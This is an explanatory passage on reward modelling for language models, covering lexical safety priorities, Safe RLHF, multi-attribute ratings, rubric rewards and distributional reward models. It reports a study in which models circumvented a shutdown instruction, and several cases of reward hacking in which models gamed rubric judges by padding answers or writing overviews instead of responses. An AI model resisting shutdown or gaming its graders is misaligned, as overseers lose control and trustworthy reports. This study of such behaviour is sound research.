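The effects of a response are uncertain. Suppose a more detailed answer about painkillers gains one point of helpfulness but has a 1% chance of causing a harm that lowers the outcome by one safety level. At 11 points per safety level, the expected loss is 0.11 points, so the more detailed answer scores higher overall. A strict priority for expected safety would still rule it out, because its expected safety is lower.

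At this weight, a one-point gain in helpfulness outweighs a 9% chance of losing a safety level. With a weight of 1,100, it would no longer outweigh a 1% chance, but a 0.01% chance would still lower the score by only 0.11 points. No finite weight works for every probability. Probabilities make expected safety continuous even if safety levels are whole numbers, so Debreu's proof applies again.

Strict priorities conflict with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which Whitfill and Slocum also assume in their theorem about comparison labels. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires a gamble between A and C to be better than B when the chance of C is small enough. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson notes that lexical utilities satisfy every other axiom of the theory. According to Suppes's (1955) review of *Decision Processes*, the book that contains Debreu's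 proof, Melvin Hausner's chapter drops the continuity axiom. Hausner represents preferences with vectors instead of single numbers.

Giving one criterion infinite weight doesn't work either. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease. The chances of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 0.000001%. If death has infinite disutility, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity, so under the theory the doctor may give any of them. A list of two numbers avoids this problem because the doctor can compare the chances of death first.

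### What comparison labels can show

Annotators who strictly prioritise safety should choose the safer response almost every time, however helpful the other response is. The better test for a strict priority is whether the share of safer choices stays constant as the less safe response becomes more helpful. Near-unanimity alone isn't enough, since annotators also agree about spelling errors. The table compares an annotator who follows a strict priority but errs 2% of the time with one whose choices follow the weight-11 score and the Bradley-Terry model. In every comparison, one response is one level safer than the other.

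| Helpfulness lead of the less safe response | Strict priority: chooses the safer response | Weight of 11: chooses the safer response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 98% | 73% |

A developer who never tests the last row could mistake the large weight for a strict priority. With a larger weight, such as 30, choices would be nearly certain in every row, including the last. If all 500 labels for a pair favour the safer response, the true choice probability could still be anything above about 99.4%, so the score gap could be anything above about 5.1. It would be more informative to ask annotators whether they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm for a much more useful answer, because anyone who accepts does not hold a strict priority.

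Fitting a score to noisy labels also turns a priority into a finite trade-off. Suppose response A has safety 1 and helpfulness 0, B has safety 0 and helpfulness 10, and C has 0 for both. The annotator with the strict priority chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 98% of the time, or at odds of 49 to 1. But if the odds for the first two pairs are 49 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model requires the odds for A over C to be 49 × 49, or 2,401, to 1. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit scores A 3.22 above B and B 3.22 above C.

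This fit ranks the responses correctly. But one safety level adds 6.44 to the score and ten points of helpfulness add 3.22, so a safety level is worth only 20 points of helpfulness. If every point of helpfulness counts equally, one extra point offsets a 5% chance of losing a safety level, a trade the annotator would never make.

Limiting the range of scores compresses the gaps further. Suppose a developer keeps all scores between −5 and 5, and there are five safety levels. To match a 98% choice probability, the least helpful response at each level must score 3.89 above the most helpful one at the level below. The four gaps between levels would take up 15.6 points, but the whole range is only 10 points wide.

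### Layered utilities

Benavoli and colleagues use the shutdown problem to examine how to build a priority into an AI system. The aim is to design a system that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise does its job well. They cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a series of tasks.

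They assume that a person's preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and that preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown. The value of an action is then a sum:

value = γ × (1 if the system obeys the shutdown instruction, otherwise 0) + value of the task

Obeying means staying on or shutting down as instructed. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the first term must depend on the instruction. A fixed bonus for staying on would give the system a reason to prevent shutdown, and a fixed bonus for being off would give it a reason to cause it. The number γ must also be greater than the largest possible difference in task value.

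If a task is worth between 0 and 10, setting γ to 11 is enough for one task. But a system that could complete three tasks by ignoring the instruction might gain 30, so γ would have to exceed 30. No finite γ works for every number of tasks. An infinite γ would remove the difference between doing the task well and doing it badly, because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 8.

Their solution is to keep the two terms as a list and compare the second entries only when the first are equal. Obeying the instruction and completing a task worth 3 scores (1, 3), which beats the (0, 30) from disobeying and completing tasks worth 30. Among actions that obey, (1, 8) beats (1, 3), so the ranking still favours more valuable work.

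Learning this structure from comparisons would be difficult. If the data omit the shutdown instruction, it becomes hidden context, and the system learns to prefer whichever state most of the labels favour. If the data include the instruction but have too few examples, the system may obey it only in some situations. Benavoli and colleagues therefore consider it more sensible to fix the shutdown term in advance and learn only the value of tasks from people's preferences, so that the priority comes from the developer rather than the labels. They leave implementing the lexicographic version to future work.

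### Separate cost models

A more established approach gives safety its own model and sets a limit. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, in which annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One set of labels trains a reward model r, and the other trains a cost model c, which gives harmful responses a cost above 0. Tuning then aims to

maximise the average of r, while keeping the average of c at or below 0

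The training algorithm gives the cost c a weight λ and maximises the average of r − λc. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the average cost is below it.

A limit on average cost is not a strict priority for low cost. Suppose a language model can give a cautious response with reward 2 and cost −1, or a risky one with reward 5 and cost 3, and its average cost must not exceed 0. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the highest average reward comes from giving the risky response 25% of the time, which brings the average cost to exactly 0. A strict priority for low cost would never allow the risky response.

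The developer could limit the cost of every response instead of the average. That would rule out the risky response, but it would still give no credit for reducing the cost of a permitted response from −1 to −50. Under a strict priority, any reduction in cost would matter more than any gain in reward.

Training with a cost limit also ends up using a single score. In the example, λ settles at 0.75, and both responses then score 2.75 on r − λc. Safe RLHF therefore trades reward against cost at a finite rate, but the training algorithm finds that rate instead of the developer choosing it. The right rate can change with the prompts or the starting model.

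*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps helpfulness and safety separate and extends the method to models that handle more than text. It instructs annotators to ignore safety when they score helpfulness. A refusal with no explanation gets 0 for helpfulness, while a detailed and well-structured response can score highly even if it raises ethical concerns. Safety has its own comparison and written explanation. This prevents annotators from making the trade-off themselves before the developer has set a limit.

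*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues work on the optimisation, using primal-dual methods, which update both the model and the weight on cost during training. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) criticises the original Safe RLHF for relying on learned reward and cost models, whose errors can hinder tuning. If the cost model underestimates a harm, a dangerous response can still fall within the cost limit. The paper also points out that Safe RLHF treats each decision independently, whereas early mistakes can compound over a long sequence of actions.

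### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Lexicographic reinforcement learning follows a strict priority more directly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives this kind of objective from axioms about preferences, for systems that take a sequence of actions. Decisions depend on the probability of staying safe and the expected total reward. In outline, a lexicographic method works like this:

1. Find the highest probability of safety that any available policy achieves, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.
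2. Keep only the policies that achieve it.
3. Choose the one with the highest expected reward.

*LexiSafe* (2026) applies a safety-first order to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of trying new actions.

The second step causes problems when a learned model scores safety, because exact ties almost never happen. A strict order would always choose a response that scored 4.031 over one that scored 4.030, and helpfulness would have almost no influence.

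One remedy is to ignore small differences in safety, but this can create cycles, as with Tversky's gambles. For example, a developer might ignore differences below 0.1 when comparing three responses with safety scores of 5.00, 4.94 and 4.88, each more helpful than the one before. The second response is then preferred to the first, and the third to the second, because they are more helpful. But the first is preferred to the third because it is safer by 0.12, which is too large a difference to ignore.

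Rounding safety scores down to whole numbers avoids cycles, but makes the boundaries between levels matter too much. The difference between 3.99 and 4.01 then outweighs any amount of helpfulness, while the difference between 4.01 and 4.99 is ignored. Stefánsson argues more generally that a lexical model of the precautionary principle permits cycles in choice, leads to paralysis, or gives the smallest possible difference in value extreme implications.

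### Are strict priorities reasonable?

Critics argue that nobody should want a system that follows a strict priority, because it would accept any loss on the second criterion for a trivial gain on the first. Suppose safety has strict priority over usefulness, and two answers about treating a burn differ only slightly in expected safety. The system would have to give the safer answer even if it left out almost everything useful. If refusing carried no risk, the system would also refuse every question whose answer carried some risk.

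Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply a priority when an action might violate it, and finds fault with each:

- Zero tolerance forbids any action with some chance of a violation. If we must never punish an innocent person, we can never punish anyone, because no verdict is completely certain.
- Maximal tolerance applies the priority only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority almost never matters.
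- A threshold allows small risks but forbids large ones. Two actions can then be acceptable separately but unacceptable together.

The threshold problem is especially serious for a chatbot because it gives so many answers. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm per answer, and each answer has a 0.9% chance. Every answer passes, but two independent answers have about a 1.8% chance of causing at least one harm, and a million answers would cause about 9,000 harms on average. If the limit instead applies to all the answers together, the chatbot has to refuse almost everyone.

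Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that strict priorities can still guide decisions under risk. Smith credits him with the idea of combining lists of utilities with *de minimis* risks, which are small enough to ignore. Smith proposes defining these risks by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. Such a rule could let someone drive to a pharmacy to buy headache tablets for a friend, even though the drive has a small chance of killing someone.

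Rejecting strict priorities leaves difficulties too. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may permit giving up arbitrarily large gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, as a strict priority for safety does. It may recommend gambling on an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous prize, or it may reject transitivity. The second feature is a danger for scores that can grow without limit, though ordinary chatbot answers rarely involve such extreme stakes.

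The objection to trivial gains is much stronger when safety is a matter of degree than when it is a clear rule. Under a rule such as "shut down when told", most actions either obey or disobey, and the many that obey are tied on safety, so helpfulness can decide between them. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown easier to handle than "do not kill" because even driving to fetch a coffee carries some risk of killing someone. When safety means a small chance of harm, most people accept some trade-off, so a finite weight may describe their judgement better than a strict priority.

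## Separate scores for separate qualities

Safe RLHF keeps separate scores for helpfulness and harm, so that a developer can limit harm while maximising helpfulness. The same approach works for any number of qualities. A multi-attribute reward is a list of scores for one response, one for each quality.

Suppose annotators rate two responses from 0 to 4 for correctness and clarity. Response A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity, because everything in it is right but few readers could follow it. Response B scores 2 and 3, because it reads well but contains serious mistakes. Both add up to 5, so a developer who has only the totals will treat them as equally good. With the separate scores, the developer can see that A needs rewriting and B needs fact-checking.

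### HelpSteer2, from ratings to reward

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built a public data set of such ratings. The data set has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which makes about 34 ratings per prompt, compared with one choice for an ordinary comparison. The researchers and their contractor kept the three annotations that agreed best, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the helpfulness ratings still differed too much. In total,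 they discarded about half of all annotations.

The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement we would expect by chance. This version squares the size of each disagreement, so a 4-point difference counts 16 times as much as a 1-point difference.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
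| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Clearer guidelines account for some of the improvement, but keeping only the three most similar annotations raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. Agreement on coherence and complexity was still low. For coherence, this may be because most responses scored near the top (the average was 3.64 out of 4), which left little real variation to agree about.

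The reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces five numbers instead of one. Training minimises the squared difference between each number and the human rating. To get a single reward for tuning, the researchers used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, so the weights don't come from anyone's stated priorities. Complexity and verbosity have no weight, so a response earns nothing directly for being long.

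The researchers partly credit the detailed ratings for their reward model's accuracy. A model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9% after training on the comparison labels in HH-RLHF. But the same base model reached only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer data set, in which one annotator rated each response on the same five attributes. Rating five attributes isn't enough, and the quality of the annotations and responses probably matters more.

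### Ratings that leak into each other

Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so one largely predicts the other. The researchers think this is because once almost every response is coherent, helpfulness depends mostly on getting the facts right. Annotators who like a response may also give it high marks for everything.

A rough calculation suggests that annotators did not judge correctness and helpfulness entirely separately. If two separate groups of three annotators rated exactly the same quality, and individuals agreed at 0.79, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives a correlation of about 0.92 between the groups' averages. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness is slightly higher, which could happen if one person's misreading affected both of their ratings. The margin is small, and having different people rate each attribute would be a better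 test.

If the correctness and helpfulness ratings mostly move together, the weights are also misleading. An extra point of correctness usually comes with almost a full point of helpfulness, so in practice the reward rises by about 1.4 instead of 0.8. That increase is three times what a point of coherence adds.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Nvidia's annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt after rating them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on both the ratings and the comparisons, using the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B.

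| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |

Rating four more attributes did not improve accuracy. With about 3,000 test pairs, sampling error alone is roughly half a percentage point, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. The researchers conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the annotations, including strength of preference.

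The last row suggests that comparisons and ratings complement each other. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Agreement between annotators was similar at first, at 0.489 for the comparisons and 0.465 for the helpfulness ratings. Agreement on the comparisons rose to 0.878 in the final data only after the researchers excluded the pairs on which annotators disagreed most and those with no overall winner. A later data set in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), consists of human preferences.

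RewardBench can't test the main benefit of separate scores, because a model gets no credit for identifying what is wrong with the losing response. Ratings also let a developer filter responses to different prompts with one threshold. A helpfulness score of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so the developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best model trained on comparisons had no such fixed scale, and its scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

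### What a weighted sum loses

Most tuning methods need a single number, so the developer usually multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, responses A and B both get 5 again, and tuning treats them the same.

Tuning on the sum can also reward bad trade-offs. If a revision lowers a response's correctness score from 3 to 1 but raises its other score from 1 to 4, the total rises from 4 to 5. Tuning then favours the revision, even though it turned a mostly correct response into a mostly wrong one.

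Other weights would prevent that trade, but some choices are impossible under any weights. Suppose a language model can write three responses, which score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.9, 1.9) for correctness and clarity, and the developer wants the balanced one. If the weight on correctness is w and the weight on clarity is 1 − w, the balanced response always gets 1.9. The higher-scoring of the other two gets at least 2, so the balanced response is never selected. Ranking responses by their lowest score would select it, and would also put B above A, but that rule gives no credit for improving any quality except the weakest.

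A developer can also use the scores without combining them into a weighted sum. In SteerLM, the language model takes the desired scores as part of its input. HelpSteer2 set these to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Someone who wanted shorter answers could ask for a lower verbosity score without collecting new labels. The paper's best SteerLM model scored 8.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions, compared with 8.13 for the model trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. On AlpacaEval it did worse, with 29.9% against 33.2%. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also uses HelpSteer2's attributes to define different targets and tests how well models can steer towards each one.

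### Weights that depend on the prompt

Correctness matters more in an answer about drug doses than in a wedding toast. If correctness gets a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.2, response A scores 3.4 and response B scores 2.2. With the weights swapped, A scores 1.6 and B scores 2.8.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a model that adjusts the weight of each quality to suit the prompt. ArmoRM predicts 19 scores, which it learned from ratings in eight data sets. A small network takes the prompt as input and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers trained this network on comparison labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, so people's choices determine how much each quality counts.

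Most of the 19 scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, which is further evidence of leakage, or of a general taste for long answers. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing multiples that removed the correlation across a reference data set. This removes the average effect of length, but it may penalise a long answer to a prompt that needs one.

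ArmoRM scored 89.0% on a version of RewardBench that included older test sets, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. The biggest improvements were in reasoning, from 86.4% to 97.3%, and in difficult chat comparisons, from 65.1% to 76.8%. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the separate scores may not account for all of the improvement. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, a doctor and a patient who type the same question get the same weights.

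*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) takes a simpler approach, scoring each response on written criteria and then fitting one weight per criterion to rankings of the responses, so anyone can see how much each criterion counts. On responses from two of three model families, the method's rankings agreed with those of ordinary reward models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. The paper cautions that closer agreement isn't necessarily desirable, and evaluates the method mainly by how models trained with it behave.

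### Checklists written for each prompt

A rubric replaces general attributes with a list of criteria for one particular prompt. A judge model, usually another language model, checks whether the response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write these lists from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. If c_j is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

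r(x, y) = (sum of w_j · c_j) / (sum of w_j)

One of their prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause complications. The table shows two imagined responses scored with their criteria and weights.

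| Criterion | Weight | Recommends the full 780 mEq, with the calculation | Recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | half met | not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | not met |
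| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | half met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward from a strict judge** | | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| **Reward from a judge that accepts half-met criteria** | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The individual verdicts show that the first response has the wrong dose. But the training algorithm receives only the total, and a slightly lenient judge gives the dangerous response a higher total. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general problem with weighted sums, since a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative it describes is to group criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Here, a developer could group the recommended dose with the formula and the calculation, so the first response would get no credit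 for its arithmetic.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall. The next table compares versions of this method on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test that is itself graded with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
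| One rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over the first row comes from showing the judge a reference answer, which adds 7.8 percentage points. Turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2. The weights seem to matter little. In a related test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

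### Rubrics against trained reward models

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares its method with judge models that give a single rating, not with reward models trained on preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the comparison with reward models. Its researchers sampled pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used different methods to decide which response was better, and tuned the model on each method's pairs with the same recipe. Skywork's reward model ranked 4th on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and ArmoRM had fallen to 24th.

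| How the better response was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge model without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same judge model with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same judge and differ only in the checklist. However, both tests measure whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required format, which suits checklists. On AlpacaEval, which covers more general requests, tuning with the Skywork model beat tuning with checklists by a large margin. Checklists therefore look better for requirements that someone can write down in advance, though a scalar reward may still do better on overall appeal.

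Developers can also combine rubrics with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a result in which exact checks for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone.

### Meeting the letter of a rubric

In early trials of the checklist method, some models learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

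In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models regrade the answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. In medicine, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, at about a third of cases, was giving credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of its parts, as in the bicarbonate example.

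A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. After training on the medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the trained model's answers were compared with the original model's by the stronger models, which chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

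Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can score higher by adding facts and disclaimers, even if some are wrong or irrelevant. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, the judges were all language models, and each setting had one training run.

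Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with expert-written criteria for complex instructions, in which the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 while average length fell by a third. The result may depend on the choice of criteria.

Several recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't train on a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. These methods may reduce exploitation, but developers still need a way to identify missing criteria.

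### The cost of more judgements

Scoring each criterion separately takes many more judgements than giving one overall rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* samples 16 responses per prompt, so checking 7.5 criteria one at a time takes 120 judgements, while a single rating per response takes 16. The checklist method needs even more because it averages 25 scores from the judge for each criterion. Scoring two responses on seven criteria takes 350 scores, whereas a trained reward model runs twice. The researchers found that they could use fewer samples with a modest loss of accuracy.

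A judge can also check the whole list in one pass, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests another way to reduce the judge's work. A simple classifier reads the verdict from the judge model's internal activity, so the judge doesn't have to write it out.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) reduces the number of criteria with a method from educational testing. An exam question that nearly everyone gets right does little to identify the better student. Similarly, the paper's model gives more weight to criteria that distinguish the current responses, and it selects which criteria to check. When used to train a small Qwen model, this approach scored an average of 1.7 points higher than a standard training method across four tests. But it assumes that all the criteria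 measure one underlying quality, so it isn't suited to cases like responses A and B, where doing better on one quality goes with doing worse on another.

Comparison labels keep one advantage over all these formats, because an annotator who chooses between two responses can react to anything in them, including qualities that nobody thought to list. HelpSteer2 has no attribute for tone, so a condescending answer loses points only if annotators mark it down under another heading. The overall helpfulness rating partly makes up for this because annotators can use it for whatever the other four attributes miss. A developer who uses a rubric can look for similar gaps by regularly asking people, or judges who haven't seen the rubric, which response they prefer overall. If their choices start to diverge from the rubric scores, as they did in the medical experiment, the rubric probably lacks something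 important.

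## A distribution of scores in place of one number

Rating each quality separately doesn't help when people disagree about the same quality. A clarity score of 2 out of 4 could mean that everyone found a response middling, or that half found it perfectly clear and half couldn't follow it. A distributional reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of one score, so it can represent these two cases differently.

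Suppose response A is worth 5 to everyone, while response B is worth 9 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%. A developer who wants the highest average value picks B, which averages 5.4. A developer who wants the best result for the worst-off 10% picks A, because that group gets 5 from A and 0 from B. The second developer needs the distribution of scores, since the averages don't show how the worst-off people fare.

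Comparison labels contain less information than these distributions. In a direct comparison, 60% of annotators choose B, but they would also choose it if they valued it at 5.1 instead of 9. To learn anything about the spread of values, a reward model needs comparisons of A and B with other responses.

### Learning the spread from comparisons

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning comes in two versions. In the Gaussian version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The model treats a comparison as one random draw from each response's normal distribution, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². The choice probability is therefore

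P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for each recorded choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this general approach, in which every response has the same fixed spread and the draws follow a different curve.

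The next table shows how comparisons can reveal the spread. Both responses have a mean of 2, and both rivals have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Beats a weak rival (mean 0) | Beats a strong rival (mean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Response with standard deviation 1 | 92% | 8% |
| Response with standard deviation 3 | 74% | 26% |

The response with the wider spread does worse against the weak rival and better against the strong one. One score per response cannot produce this pattern, because the response with the higher score should do better against every rival.

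Estimating a mean and a standard deviation for each response requires a good deal of data on each one. Adding a constant to all the means doesn't change the choice probabilities, as with Bradley-Terry scores, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number. So n responses to a prompt have 2n − 2 free numbers and n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities from which to determine them. Three responses have 4 free numbers but only 3 probabilities, so at least four responses are needed. Most data sets have two responses per prompt, so the network has to assume that similar responses to other prompts have similar spreads.

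Drawing the scores independently is also a strong assumption. Suppose B+ is a slightly improved copy of B, worth 9.1 to the people who like B and 0.1 to the rest. Everyone prefers B+ to B. But a model that has the correct distribution for each response and draws from them independently will sometimes compare a low value of B+ with a high value of B, so it predicts that B+ wins only 76% of the time.

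A normal curve also fits B badly. With B's true mean of 5.4 and standard deviation of 4.4, the curve puts 11% of its probability below 0 and predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, when the actual rate is 60%. The categorical version of the method avoids this by giving a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate groups. It calculates the probability that the first response is chosen by adding the probabilities of every pair of scores in which that response scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

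### Which annotators disagree with which

Suppose annotators compare a blunt answer with a tactful one on two prompts, one about a failing business and one about a poem. On each prompt, half of them prefer the blunt answer. The same half might prefer it both times, forming two camps, or the preferences on the two prompts might be unrelated, forming four equal groups. Either way, the pooled labels are split evenly on each prompt.

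*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same choice probabilities. Without a record of who gave each label, even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to identify the true mixture. A developer who records annotators' identities can distinguish the two camps from the four groups if enough people judge both prompts.

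### A test with conflicting labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on HH-RLHF, a data set that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model can often predict the annotator's instructions from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts are written to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers therefore deliberately strengthened the conflict between the two standards by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

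The first measurement was the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses' mean scores. The rest came from the spread within each response's distribution.

| Training labels | Gaussian version | Categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling the labels lowered the share in both versions, as expected if the hidden instruction adds spread. But a value of 0.53 indicates a serious conflict in one column and no mixing of instructions in the other, so a developer needs a comparable data set to interpret the figures.

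The researchers then asked whether the spread could help a reward model reject harmful answers to jailbreaks. One prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The Gaussian model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a wider spread. The refusal had the higher score at a low quantile, which is a score that only a small share of the distribution falls below.

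The next table compares models trained on the pooled labels.

| Model and scoring rule | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. When scored by their means, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. With cautious scoring, the better of the two made 25 errors on the test's 187 pairs of answers, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The Gaussian model made 38, and its improvement over the ordinary model could be chance. The reward models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not tune a language model on the cautious scores.

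### Quantiles learned from ratings

If annotators give ratings, a model can learn quantiles directly. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) applies this to reward models that predict ratings of separate attributes, and proposes using the resulting quantiles to make tuning more cautious.

Quantile regression penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 10% quantile, the loss multiplies every overestimate by 0.9 and every underestimate by 0.1. Suppose six people give response B a 9 and four give it a 0. A prediction of 5 has a loss of 0.9 × 5 for each of the four low ratings and 0.1 × 4 for each of the six high ones, or 20.4 in total. A prediction of 0 has the lowest possible loss, 5.4. With equal weights, the best prediction would be the median, 9.

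This method can learn that B is worth 9 to some people and 0 to others, which comparisons of A and B could never show. But it has the weaknesses of ratings, and it needs the individual ratings, because B's average of 5.4 doesn't show that people disagreed about B.

### Scores from 1 to 9

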